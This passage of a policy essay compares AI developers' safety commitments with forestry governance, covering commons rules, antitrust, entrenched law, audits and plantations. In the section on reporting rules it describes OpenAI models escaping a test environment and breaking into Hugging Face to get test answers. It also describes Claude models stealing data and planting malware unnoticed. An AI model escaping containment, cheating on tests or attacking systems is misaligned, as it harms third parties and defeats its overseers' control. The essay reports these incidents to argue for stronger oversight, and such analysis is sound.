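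The code ran into trouble before anyone could tell whether Article X worked. SPIB's *Lumber Grade Marking History 1934*, an industry body's account, describes uneven compliance, the suspension of minimum prices and attempts to enforce the code through the courts. Companies that obeyed the code were at a disadvantage against those that did not. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the whole code system in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. It ruled that Congress had given the president too much power to make law and had regulated trade within states.

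The legal challenge concerned rules on selling chickens, not selective logging, but Article X depended on the same act and lost its legal force too. Some regional lumber associations kept their forestry rules as voluntary guidance, but could no longer enforce them against companies that refused to join in.

Lumber companies accepted shared conservation rules partly because the code also promised them higher prices. Such a bargain can bring in reluctant companies, but customers pay the higher prices, and the conservation rules depend on the whole bargain surviving.

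### Village forests

Some villages have kept shared rules in place for far longer. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed forests, pastures or water together, in some cases for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel set up an association in 1483 to regulate its shared land. Its forester marked the trees that villagers could fell, and households cut and stacked them together. They then drew lots for the stacks, so nobody gained by making one stack better than the rest.

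Japanese villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. They set dates for cutting, and some employed detectives to patrol the land. The detectives could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules.

Ostrom compared these successes with shared resources that people had ruined, and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, found broad support for these conditions in 91 later studies. AI developers meet few of the eight conditions.

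The villagers knew exactly who had a right to the forest and could keep everyone else out, but the developers in an agreement can't stop a start-up or a foreign laboratory from training a powerful model. The villages also had easy ways to settle disputes and a scale of penalties that started small, so they could punish a minor offence without expelling anyone. AI developers can hardly penalise one another except by leaving the agreement, which ends the restraint for everybody.

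Monitoring is the hardest condition to meet. A felled tree leaves a stump, but AI training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to a June 2026 Anthropic post that Quartz describes. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that they wanted developers and governments to have the option of pausing together. They argued that developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each must be able to verify that the others had stopped.

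The payoff table shows how much monitoring matters. Suppose Careful and Rival face the same choice repeatedly, and each will permanently stop pausing once it catches the other cheating. If cheating is discovered after one round, keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of a further round is above 33%. If discovery takes two rounds, the chance has to be above 58%. If a developer believes that whoever wins this round will win for good, it expects no further rounds, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it from cheating.

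AI developers meet Ostrom's condition that the people who follow the rules can help write them. But the villagers who wrote Törbel's rules would have lost their own firewood if the forest failed, whereas most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in the developers' agreements.

### What the developers have agreed

The sixteen developers that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks also made a joint pause commitment. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included American, European, South Korean and Chinese companies, so the agreement covered many of the rivals that Anthropic later worried about.

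Each company chose its own thresholds, though, and faced no penalty for missing the February 2025 deadline. Williams and Freund counted twelve developers with frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the sixteen signatories still had none about a year after the deadline. Anthropic's argument for its 2026 rewrite implies that it did not expect all the other signatories to stop when they had promised to.

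Some developers had already made their safeguards depend on their rivals'. The April 2025 clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

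Anthropic had a clause of this kind from the beginning, and later widened it. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always contained such language, though he concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

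There is a good case for these clauses. A promise to stop whatever happens is hard to believe if stopping alone is pointless, while a conditional promise is one the developer may still want to keep. The threat to relax could also discourage rivals from relaxing first. But each developer decides for itself when its clause applies. If one relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down, but it still ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of a less careful company.

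A clause about competitors can also strengthen a company's safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they cost about the same. If several developers adopted this clause, one company's improvement could spread to the rest. Because of the cost condition, the clause would do little to spread expensive measures such as a pause.

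The White House accord of 29 September 2026 brought together the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining access they should not have.

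Outside audits would be an improvement for any company that doesn't already have them. But an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without confirming that they are strict enough, and the steps include no shared limit on risk. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. It is hard to see how they could, since the auditors' reports go to each company's own board. Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, which might police the companies better if it can see those reports.

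The previous month, the main developers had met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for government review of their most capable models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the details are private and that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, but a company that hasn't seen the rules can't follow them or tell whether its rivals do.

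Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful even if some developers stay out, because a company can fix a fault that another has found. A limit on dangerous models would need wider membership, and the Paris Call has no such limit.

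### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law, which the Lumber Code suspended, is another obstacle for developers that want a stricter agreement. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like one. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

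Similar public statements are not normally enough to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show that they conspired. An actual agreement to pause would be riskier, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

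Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies that may agree to delay a product for safety could use the same meetings to protect their profits. The Lumber Code's minimum prices show how readily an industry combines public goals with its own interests. Guidance could allow companies to share test results and incident warnings, which helps with safety and does little to restrict competition, but a joint pause would probably need something stronger than guidance.

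Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that binds all of them, even if the same terms would be illegal as a private agreement. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, proposes such a law, modelled on the regulation of aircraft. An outside body would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Amodei added to the proposal evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also wants states to be able to set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas.

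Amodei has an interest in such a law, because it would hold back rivals that spend less on safety than Anthropic does. It would also remove Anthropic's main reason for not pausing, at least with respect to American rivals. Foreign developers could still continue, though the government could restrict their sales in the United States. When American loggers cut less timber on public land in the West, Canadian loggers replaced more than a quarter of the reduction.

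## Can law and outside inspection make a commitment stick?

A law like the one Amodei proposes would bind every American developer, but a later Congress could repeal it, and developers could ignore it if nobody could catch them. Lawmakers can guard against repeal by entrenching a law, which means making it harder to repeal than it was to adopt. The strongest example in forestry is New York, whose constitution has protected the public forests of the Adirondack and Catskill mountains since 1895.

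### "Forever wild"

In 1885 New York's legislature passed an ordinary law that created a Forest Preserve and ordered that its lands "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands". Two years later it let officials sell timber and land at the preserve's edges, and in 1893 it gave them wider powers to sell timber, lease camp sites and build roads. *Protect the Adirondacks! Inc. v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation* (Rivera, 2021), a judgment of the state's highest court, describes how public anger led a convention in 1894 to put the same words into the state constitution. The convention also banned anyone from selling, removing or destroying the preserve's timber, so the new rule was stricter as well as harder to change.

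An amendment to the constitution needs approval from the legislature, then from a newly elected legislature, and then from a majority of voters. Modern Courts, a court-reform group, adds that voters can choose every 20 years to call a new convention.

The court counted 19 amendments to the clause by 2021, and voters approved another in 2025. None repealed it. Nearly all made an exception for a particular project, such as a road, a ski area or a power line, and the later ones usually required somebody to add land to the preserve in return. The examples below come from two pages by the conservation group Protect the Adirondacks, *Article XIV Section 1 of NYS Constitution Has Been Amended 15 Times* and, for 2025, *New York State Voters Pass Article 14 Constitutional Amendment*.

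| Year | Purpose | Land affected (acres) | Land added in return (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Interstate highway | up to 300 | none |
| 1963 | Village rubbish dump | 10 | 30 |
| 1979 | Exchange with a paper company | about 8,500 | about 8,500 |
| 1995 | Town cemetery | about 12 | about 144 |
| 2007 | Drinking-water wells | 1 | at least 12 |
| 2025 | Olympic ski trails | up to 323 | at least 2,500 |

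The term "sustained yield" stayed in American forest law while its meaning changed. New York's basic rule has kept its meaning, and its exceptions, now more than a thousand words long, are written out for anyone to read.

The constitution also lets the state sue to enforce the clause, and any citizen can sue with permission from an appeals court, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations of article; how restrained*. In 1930 the state's highest court blocked a bobsleigh run for the Winter Olympics that would have taken about 4.5 acres out of 1.9 million. In 2021 it blocked 27 miles of snowmobile trails that would have destroyed 25,000 trees, most of them less than three inches across. Both times the court rejected the argument that the damage was acceptable because it was small compared with the whole forest. If the court had accepted that argument once, later governments could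 have used it to justify other small projects.

A dissenting judge said that the trail plan would also have closed snowmobile routes deep in the forest and moved the traffic closer to roads. If so, the ruling may have blocked a change that would have helped the wildlife.

The clause has not prevented every breach. In the spring of 2019 a state authority cut thousands of trees at an Olympic sports complex near Lake Placid, relying on a lower court's ruling in favour of the snowmobile trails. An appeals court overturned that ruling in July, but by then the authority had finished cutting. The 2025 amendment made the site lawful, six years after negotiations began. Voters approved it by only 52% to 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *New York 2025 ballot measures*, even though the group that had objected to the cutting supported the amendment.

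Most AI rules would be hard to entrench like this. New York's clause is a simple ban, and a felled tree was as easy to recognize in 2021 as in 1930. A threshold for dangerous AI models can go out of date within months, long before two legislatures and the voters could change it. Lawmakers would do better to entrench only the parts that should last, such as a duty to publish test results or a right for citizens to sue.

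### Contracts that entrench bad terms

A government can also bind its successors with a contract, because breaking one may be expensive. But a contract protects its terms even when they are bad, and the US Forest Service agreed to some very poor terms in Alaska.

In the 1950s the Forest Service wanted pulp mills in the Tongass National Forest to create year-round jobs. It signed 50-year contracts with the Ketchikan Pulp Company and a Japanese-owned company later called Alaska Pulp. Sisk's *The Southeastern Alaska Timber Industry* reports that the contracts promised the companies a total of 13.5 billion board feet of timber. The companies did not have to bid against anyone, and they took the lead in choosing where to log. The service's leading specialist in timber inventories warned that the forest could not supply all five mills then planned and asked for a new inventory, but the service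 went ahead.

The companies paid very little for some of this timber. Alaska Pulp paid $1.47 per thousand board feet from 1986 until a revised contract raised the price to $127, according to a trade-press item called *Price hike*. The old contract had allowed price increases only at the end of each five-year period. Ketchikan Pulp could pay with credits for the logging roads it built, and by 1993 it had paid for 73% of its timber this way, according to GAO's *Tongass Timber Reform Act* (1995).

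In 1990, Congress protected a million acres of the Tongass from logging and repealed a 1980 guarantee that the forest would supply at least 450 million board feet a year. But the Forest Service still had to supply timber to the two companies under their contracts, which ended only after the mills got into financial trouble.

Alaska Pulp closed its pulp mill in September 1993. The next year the Forest Service cancelled the company's contract with 17 years left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activists Cheer U.S. Decision to Annul Alaska Timber Deal*. In a letter to the company, summarised in the Congressional Record (1994), the service argued that the contract required a pulp mill to operate year-round. A federal court decided in 2004 that the company had not been in breach at the time, though the court blamed the closure on weak markets and debt rather than on the 1990 reform.

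Ketchikan's mill stopped making pulp in March 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pulp Nonfiction*. To end that contract, the government paid Ketchikan Pulp and its parent company $140 million and let them cut another 300 million board feet of timber.

By the 1940s, the Simpson Logging Company of Shelton, Washington, had only enough timber of its own for about eight more years. A 1944 law let the Forest Service manage public and private forests as a single unit. Under the Shelton agreement of 1946, Simpson could buy timber from the national forest without competition for 100 years while the trees on its own land grew back. Sowards notes in *A Failed Experiment in Shelton* that no other company ever completed an agreement of this kind.

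Timber companies had worried about who would decide whether a partner had broken the rules. Hoover (1978), in *Public Law 273 Comes to Shelton*, reports that they wanted a board of three arbitrators. Each side would choose one, and they would choose the third together. Officials would discuss a board but insisted that the secretary of agriculture and the attorney general keep control of disputes. The public got a hearing before an agreement began but was not a party to it.

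The company and the Forest Service ended the agreement by mutual consent in 2002, 44 years early. Environmentalists complained that it had allowed too much logging. Sowards also counts it as an economic failure, because Simpson's workforce had fallen from over 6,000 to 1,400. That comparison is doubtful, since in a 1942 report the Forest Service counted only about 1,300 people who earned their living directly from Simpson's plants in the area. The two figures may cover different groups of workers.

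A contract protects a policy only as long as one of the parties wants to enforce it. The pulp companies wanted their timber, so the Tongass contracts outlasted the policy behind them. At Shelton neither side wanted to continue, and nobody else could object. The habitat plan for Pacific Lumber's redwoods did protect a forest through a change of owner, but there a public agency had reason to enforce it. AI developers have made binding contracts mainly about money. If Anthropic stops paying for the computing power it has ordered, its suppliers can sue, but in most cases outsiders can't sue if it breaks a published safety promise.

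### Does inspection improve forests?

A right to sue is not much use unless someone notices the breach. The lawsuits over the spotted owl depended on biologists who had gone into the forests to count the birds.

*Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) studied 178 groups of forest users, using data from an international research programme that collects the same kinds of information in each country. Forests tended to be in better condition, as assessed by a forester, where people regularly monitored the rules and punished offenders. This was still true after the study allowed for whether the group had a formal organisation, how much it depended on the forest and how well its members cooperated in general.

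The study cannot show that enforcement caused the difference. People may guard a forest more carefully when it is already in good condition, because there is more in it to steal. But the result suggests that good relations and a formal committee are poor substitutes for checking.

Forest certification is closer to what many people propose for AI. The Forest Stewardship Council, an international organisation founded in 1993, sets standards for forest management. An owner who wants to use its label pays an approved private company to inspect the forest. Owners who already manage their land well can get the label most easily, so comparing certified forests with all others would be misleading. The best studies therefore match certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compare how both changed over time.

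Certification has had mixed results. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but increased the area of forest broken up by small clearings. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) studied three schemes, including the Forest Stewardship Council's, that aimed to stop companies from replacing natural forest with plantations. It found that deforestation fell by between 2% and 23% on participating properties.

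Other studies found no benefit. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) could not detect any effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico (*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*). Villalobos, Coria and Nordén (2018) found that certified small owners in Sweden did no better on any of the environmental outcomes measured (*Has Forest Certification Reduced Forest Degradation in Sweden?*). They recommended stricter standards and better monitoring.

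Certification seems to achieve most where it makes owners change what they do. The Chilean schemes set out to stop a specific and visible practice, the clearing of natural forest, and companies had been doing a lot of it. An owner who already meets the standard can get the label without changing anything. Similarly, if the first AI developers to volunteer for audits are those with the least to fix, the audits could look successful without having made any model safer.

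### What the law requires when a framework changes

California, New York and the European Union have begun to regulate frontier safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act.

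| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| If a framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Send each update to the EU's AI Office, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

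The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, so the European fine could influence decisions that the Californian one could not. A public finding that a developer had broken its own framework might still hurt it more than the fine, by damaging its reputation.

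These rules do not require developers to list every change to their commitments. Zhu distinguishes between explaining why a framework changed and listing every change. A developer could satisfy California's rule by publishing a new framework with an honest paragraph about making its commitments more realistic, without mentioning that it had loosened a dozen of them. SB 53 also does not define a "material" change. The European code's changelog comes closer to a list, but it does not have to cover each commitment. The public may also see only a summary of the framework, because the full text goes to the AI Office.

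By Zhu's strict count, nearly two thirds of past changes were silent. Zhu found that longer explanations did not clearly help readers identify changes, but accounts that listed more separate items left out less. A marked-up copy is better still. When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed two of them, or learned only vaguely what they were.

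Readers also need the old text. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with these laws, and its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a file with different text under the same address or version number. Legislators could fix much of this cheaply by requiring a marked-up copy of every revision and a permanent archive of old versions.

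The duty to follow a published framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, but the developer writes the promise and can rewrite it. A lawyer who wants to keep the company out of court will prefer a vague commitment to one with a number in it. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement five months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason. Legislators could remove the temptation to write vague commitments by setting some minimum commitments themselves.

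### The attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their test. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that this incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, physical injury and events that make a catastrophe more likely, so a break-in that only exposed another company's data does not clearly fit.

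OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or testing. It would define these as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that broke only into its own developer's computers, though OpenAI also proposed stronger protections against models that get round internal security. Like Amodei's proposal, the request would put the same costs on OpenAI's competitors.

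A duty to report works only if the developer knows what happened. Anthropic learned of the three break-ins by its Claude models months afterward, when it searched its records following OpenAI's announcement. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another. Nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these attacks only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is fair for the three Claude cases but a little too strong for the Hugging Face case, because the victim's own security team had spotted suspicious activity.

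On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which is a kind of inspection the company cannot refuse. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the court has yet to rule on this one. California's case may also be harder to win than the spotted owl case, which rested on a specific duty to protect wildlife, because the two sides are likely to argue about which safeguards a careful developer would have had.

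### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety claims more closely than any law requires. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) together with a review by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models pursuing harmful aims of their own was very low but "not fully negligible".

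In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an uncensored report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, followed by a revised version three weeks later. METR (2026) reviewed both and explained how its two reviews differed, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. Around the same time, it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it points out, nothing withheld from the public was important to its conclusions. Statements like this let companies keep information confidential while telling the public whether that information affected the conclusions.

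According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's next big report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages and covered the dangers of misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the part about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

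In a review published in October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

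This doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement, because a reassuring result from a weak test should reassure people very little. To use invented figures, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods produce a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high, a reassuring report should lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods instead missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report should lower it to under 3%.

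METR's main reason for agreeing will also stop applying as the models improve, so it will need to review them again. Similarly, a forester who approves this year's felling because the loggers have only hand saws needs to reassess when they buy machines.

The review shows that an outsider can look at confidential evidence and still publish an unwelcome opinion. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have thought the company's monitoring was stronger than METR judged it to be. However, METR depended on Anthropic for the evidence and had no legal power to demand more.

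### What an inspector can measure

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), sets out the most detailed plan for going further. Independent auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training methods, the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, since a model can do harm before anyone outside it has access to the model. Many of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, so some could gain from the plan.

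The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and take less on trust. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so for now even a good audit depends partly on the developer's honesty.

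Forest inspectors have an easier job than AI auditors. They can count stumps, bore into trees and compare satellite images from different years, all without relying on the owner's records. A forest also changes slowly enough for an inventory to stay useful for years, whereas a developer can alter a model or its safeguards overnight. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if those assumptions stop being true. They would combine occasional deep inspections with continuous automated checks.

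As AI models get better at recognising tests, an auditor may also learn only how a model behaves during an audit. Forest inspectors don't have this problem when they measure trees, because measuring a tree doesn't change its size.

In other ways an AI company should be easier to inspect than a forest. An auditor can run the same test on a model thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. Computers can also record everything a model does, which helps an auditor if the company stores the record and an outsider can confirm that nobody has edited it. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins late, which suggests that the evidence was in its files for months before anyone looked.

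But auditors would still need to know what result counts as safe. The German forester had a figure for the normal stock and could say that a forest was 20,000 m³ short of it. No similar figure exists for how much risk a model may pose, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Until there is one, auditors can check whether a company kept its commitments more reliably than they can judge whether those commitments were adequate.

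### Who pays and appoints the inspector?

A forest owner who wants a label chooses and pays the certifying company. The certifier may lose the owner's business if it is too strict, so it has a reason to be lenient. The companies that signed the White House accord are also to choose and pay their own auditors.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can matter a lot. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers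 also paid these auditors more for accurate work.

Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories audited under it also polluted less. Because the researchers made all the changes together, we cannot tell which mattered most. Measuring chimney smoke is also far simpler than judging an AI developer's safeguards. But if auditors understate pollution that another inspector can measure again, they would have even more room to be lenient where the verdict depends on judgement.

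Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

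A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield support it partly because it would create a market for this work. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the idea. A market could attract more experts, but if developers can choose which licensed organisation judges them, they may pick the least demanding.

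METR avoids part of the problem because it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. It still needs developers' permission to inspect them. Donors can also lose interest, and an organisation funded by donations may struggle to inspect every developer whenever its models change. Government inspectors would have steadier funding and could demand access by law, but politicians could suppress awkward findings. The American testing centre has already stopped publishing its safety reports.

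The Gujarat arrangement would avoid some of these weaknesses. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent body could assign their auditors at random and have a second team repeat part of each audit. The main difficulty is finding enough qualified people who neither work for a developer nor hope to. If only two or three organisations can do the work, random assignment will not change much, and a developer will soon know all of them.

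## When does keeping the plan do harm?

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can only confirm that a developer kept its commitment. Keeping it may still have been a mistake. In forestry, people have sometimes followed expensive plans for decades and ended up with forests that nobody wanted.

### Oaks for the Swedish navy

*Visingsö’s Oak Forest* reports that Sweden lost the oak forests of Swedish Pomerania after the Napoleonic Wars, when it still built its warships of oak. A county-by-county inspection found too few oaks left. In 1829 parliament therefore approved a plan to plant about 61 hectares of oak a year for 200 years, or 12,250 hectares in all, according to Johansson’s *Ekhistoria från Blekinge & Visingsö*.

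Planting began in late 1831 on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern. Mild weather let workers plant more than 23,000 oaks by Christmas, according to Karlsson, Näsén Ahlbäck and colleagues (2025), in *SLU:s gamla paradförsök av ek, lärk, ask, lind, tall och sitkagran*. Workers also planted ash, elm and maple among the oaks and filled some of the gaps where seedlings had died. By 1841 they had planted about 235 hectares, 38% of the area the plan required in ten years.

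Around 1850 the island was nearly full, and the king asked for new sites. Parliament refused to hand over a royal estate at Läckö because it lay too far north and its farmland was too valuable. Critics had also begun to point out that the navy might no longer be building wooden ships by the time the oaks were ready. Johansson thinks the success of the American ironclad *Monitor* in 1862 probably convinced most people that the critics were right, and the state dropped its plans for further planting.

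Foresters kept tending their existing oaks under at least four successive state bodies. In 1975 the head of the navy learned that the first trees were ready and turned them down. According to Jönköping Municipality, none of the timber was ever used for its original purpose.

The loss was smaller than the story suggests. The forest covers about 360 hectares, because Sweden carried out only 3% of the plan before it stopped. Parliament had approved the planting in yearly instalments, so it could stop when the navy's needs changed. The trees it had already paid for also had other uses, since they grew tall and straight, which suits makers of flooring and whisky barrels. SLU's *Nära målgång efter 125 år* (2019), a newsletter from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, values several of the oaks in its measured plots at about 10,000 kronor each, though some have worryingly thin crowns.

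### A forest of one species

German foresters had less luck with Norway spruce. During the nineteenth century they replaced many mixed woods with spruce, often planted in straight rows of a single age, which brought real forests closer to the "normal forest" in their textbooks. The first crop grew so well and earned so much that few owners wanted to go back to mixed woods. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott writes that the second crop did much worse because the first had used up nutrients that the old forest had built up in the soil. He quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30% of its production over two or three generations.

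Foresters have disputed whether plantations become less productive over time. The first serious reports of decline came from Saxony in the 1920s, and Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, blames much of that decline on planting spruce on unsuitable sites. According to FAO's *Evidence of productivity changes*, later investigations did not confirm that the problem was extensive. Results from plantations elsewhere have been mixed.

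| Plantation | How later crops compared | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% worse; later crops better than the first | Burning and weeds, which foresters then dealt with |
| Pine, Swaziland (most soils) | Third crop 11% larger than the second | Better seedlings may have helped |
| Chinese fir, China | Second crop about 10% worse, third up to 40% worse again | Burning, erosion and removal of all plant matter |

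At worst, the third crop of Chinese fir yielded 54% as much as the first. But FAO warns that foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next, and that older studies mostly looked at places where somebody had already noticed a problem. The Swaziland figures, which are among the best, come from Evans's own measurements.

*Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) reports that spruce and beech stands on the region's oldest experimental plots add 10 to 30% more volume than in 1960, mainly because of warmer weather and a longer growing season. This makes Scott's figure doubtful as a description of German forests in general. However, the plantations could still have damaged the soil, with the better climate hiding the effect on growth.

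Scott's other charge, that uniform forests are more vulnerable to storms and pests, has held up better. Suppose each tree species has a 5% chance per decade of being wiped out by a pest. A pure spruce forest has a 5% chance of losing all its trees. A forest with equal amounts of five species loses the same share of its trees on average, but if the pests strike independently, its chance of losing them all is about one in three million.

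The mixed forest also suffers some loss in 23% of decades, compared with 5% for the pure one. Over an 80-year rotation, about two thirds of pure forests would suffer no loss. A comparison of past results would therefore usually favor the pure forest, even though it is riskier.

Droughts from 2018 onward weakened Germany's spruces, which need water to make the resin that keeps out bark beetles. The beetles bred under the bark and flew to the next tree, which in a plantation was another spruce of the same age. The German Aerospace Center used satellite images to measure about 501,000 hectares of tree loss between January 2018 and April 2021, nearly 5% of the country's forest. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which reproduces part of a Science article by Gabriel Popkin, describes a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares in 2002 and planned to sell the spruce. Within a few years,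 one of their shady hillsides had turned to brambles.

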